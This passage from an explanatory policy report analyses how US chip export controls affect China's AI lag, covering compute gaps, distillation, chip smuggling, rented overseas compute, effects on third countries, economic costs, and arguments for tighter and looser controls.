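| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145 |
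| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored two points below Grok 4 with less than 1% of the compute. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, since GPT-5 scored higher with far less compute. But GPT-5 still used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that, between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models took an average of seven months to match a score first reached by an American model, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. UK AISI has put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

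Benchmark scores may understate the lag, because developers can train models to do well on the tests. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint US–UK assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. But Artificial Analysis recently changed its method, so the 18-point difference can't be compared with earlier ones. From 2023 until the autumn of 2026, the lag did not close or clearly widen, although the United States tightened its chip rules several times.

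### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap

A 16-fold gap in compute is a smaller gap in time than it sounds, because everyone's compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that developers of frontier language models have used about five times as much training compute each year since 2020. At that rate, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current level in:

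log 16 ÷ log 5 = about 1.7 years, or 21 months

Training methods improve too. A common rough estimate is that developers need only a third as much compute each year to get the same result. If both sides share those improvements, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year:

log 16 ÷ log 15 = about 1 year

IFP's own analysis, as Heffernan summarizes it, gives a lag of about 13 months, but the lag IFP observed was around 6.5 months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation from American models.

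Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods, or training on their models' outputs (distillation). The first two don't clearly favor the developer with less compute, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and also read what Chinese developers publish. Distillation helps the follower more. Epoch AI thinks it can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy.

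Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller models retain less of the original model's ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the smallest model trained on its outputs scored 33.8%.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture. Distillation and the architecture changes could both have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each did without seeing the training data.

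Chinese developers have also used better chips than the export rules were meant to allow. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that developers trained six leading Chinese models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

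The quality of the best Chinese model may also be a poor measure of the controls' effect. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make one excellent product, but not many. Similarly, a Chinese developer can put most of its chips into one flagship model and have few left for experiments or customers. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which fits this argument, but low prices and free model weights would also reduce their revenue.

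### What would have happened without the controls

The United States would probably have led in compute without the export controls. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that large American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. The controls may explain part of that difference, since Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that suppliers won't sell them. China had also started trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, so the controls don't fully explain Huawei's progress.

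The controls have stopped large orders, which is the clearest sign that they limit supply. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk calculates that these chips would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies rent abroad in total.

ChinaTalk has also modeled the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented compute, measured as the delay before Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In the model, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, so stopping half would add five or six months.

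Whether this forecast holds depends heavily on enforcement. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites in ChinaTalk's count, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exclusion for recommender systems broadly, much of that computing power could stay available. ChinaTalk also expects models to be delayed less than compute, because distillation would still help.

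The next Chinese releases will provide some evidence of the chip rule's effect, but safeguards against distillation improved at about the same time. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source told Reuters that the better safeguards were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a few days when Reuters reported this, and existing data centers have until February to get licenses, so it can't explain much of the first delay.

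In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on compute to hurt the long initial training that a new flagship needs. Moonshot is a good test of the second effect because it prefers to rent compute abroad. A source said the usual six months between its major releases could become a year or more if it lost all its foreign compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. The forecast will have been wrong if Moonshot loses that access and still releases a much better model early in 2027.

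### What Chinese developers say limits them

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These statements deserve some weight because executives of listed companies have little reason to tell investors about a problem that doesn't exist.

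Other Chinese executives have been more optimistic, or have given different assessments on different occasions. Z.ai's Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap with American AI might be widening, but in June he said that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable before early 2027. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions. Huawei has an interest in that claim because it sells the replacement chips.

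Within China, the controls may do more to limit which companies can train frontier models than to prevent such training altogether. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, other sources of income, and priority access to the best Chinese chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer of these advantages and need to release new models regularly to keep raising money. A long chip shortage could therefore leave only a few large companies training frontier models in China.

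Developers also have to choose between training now and preparing for the next restriction. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) describes this trade-off. At DeepSeek, for example, while engineers are rewriting software for Huawei's chips, they aren't improving the company's next model.

### Countries outside the rivalry

According to Epoch AI's customs figures, countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI compute, and foreign companies use some of it. Between January and October 2026, sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably have Chinese tenants added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. Malaysia gained construction work, electricity sales and rent from this, but little computing power for its own researchers.

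Much of that business is now at risk. Oracle canceled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns. Bankers are reconsidering loans to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare capacity. Local companies, such as Malaysian banks, can still rent the same chips under the rule and could benefit if operators cut prices.

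The Gulf states have gained more direct access. Nvidia rates each GB300 at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100 at 8-bit precision. G42 and Humain are each allowed to buy 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to roughly 88,000 H100s per company. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. However, the Gulf companies may not have installed all the chips they are allowed to buy.

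African countries are working on a much smaller scale. In 2025, Cassava Technologies announced plans to install about 12,000 Nvidia chips in its African data centers over several years, starting with 3,000 in South Africa. Lack of money and reliable electricity is probably a bigger obstacle than US export licensing, although Egypt, one of the countries in Cassava's plans, does need US licenses.

### What the controls cost

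Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025 because of the license requirement for the H20, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Its revenue from data-center processors in that quarter was still $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier. Demand elsewhere more than made up for the loss, though it might not in a year when Nvidia had chips left over.

Lower sales could also reduce research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that looked for this effect at 30 companies and found no harm to innovation. The study came out before the H20 restrictions and the 2026 rules, so it can't rule out harm from those.

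In another paper from 2024, CSIS warns of customers "designing out" American parts, which means changing products so they no longer need them. This loss is harder to measure because it builds up slowly. A Chinese server maker that has spent two years redesigning its machines around Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia even if the controls end.

Checks and delays also burden companies. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about 100 more license applications a year under the November rule, but one application can delay an entire data center. The Financial Times reports that the foundry restrictions have also delayed phone chips, including some for Xiaomi.

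### The case for tighter controls

Advocates of tighter controls can argue that existing controls work where governments enforce them, and that China keeps up largely through gaps in them. IFP estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, so removing both would cut the total by more than 40%. Better defenses against distillation could then lengthen China's lag from about six months toward the 13 months that IFP's calculation implies. Huawei couldn't quickly replace the lost chips, since Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

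The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200s would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. On IFP's figures, those chips would raise the total computing power China can use by about two-thirds.

The small Chinese training runs, the executives' complaints and the rejected H200 applications all support this case. The main evidence against it is that the lag stayed near seven months through several rounds of controls. Advocates can reply that those rounds were leaky, which is true, but the next round may leak too. They also have to explain how the extra months would be used, because a longer lead is worth more if American developers use it to make their models safe than if they release them sooner.

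### The case for looser controls

Critics of the controls can argue that the United States is giving up China's dependence on American technology in return for a short delay. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly warns that limiting access for countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia could lead to "an alternate AI stack" centered on China. Some critics add that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, so the controls may speed up China's progress.

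DeepSeek offers the best support for this view, as it has reportedly been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei says its next training chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, expect that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips.

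The evidence that the controls have backfired is still weak. Huawei already can't meet demand, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory. Beijing's guidance against buying American chips also suggests that looser rules wouldn't keep China dependent on them for long. American developers can copy any efficient method that a Chinese company publishes, then use it with far more chips.

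DeepSeek V5 could change this assessment. If DeepSeek trains it mainly on Huawei's chips and it comes close to the American frontier, Chinese developers will have a real alternative to Nvidia, though perhaps only the few companies that can get enough of those chips could use it.
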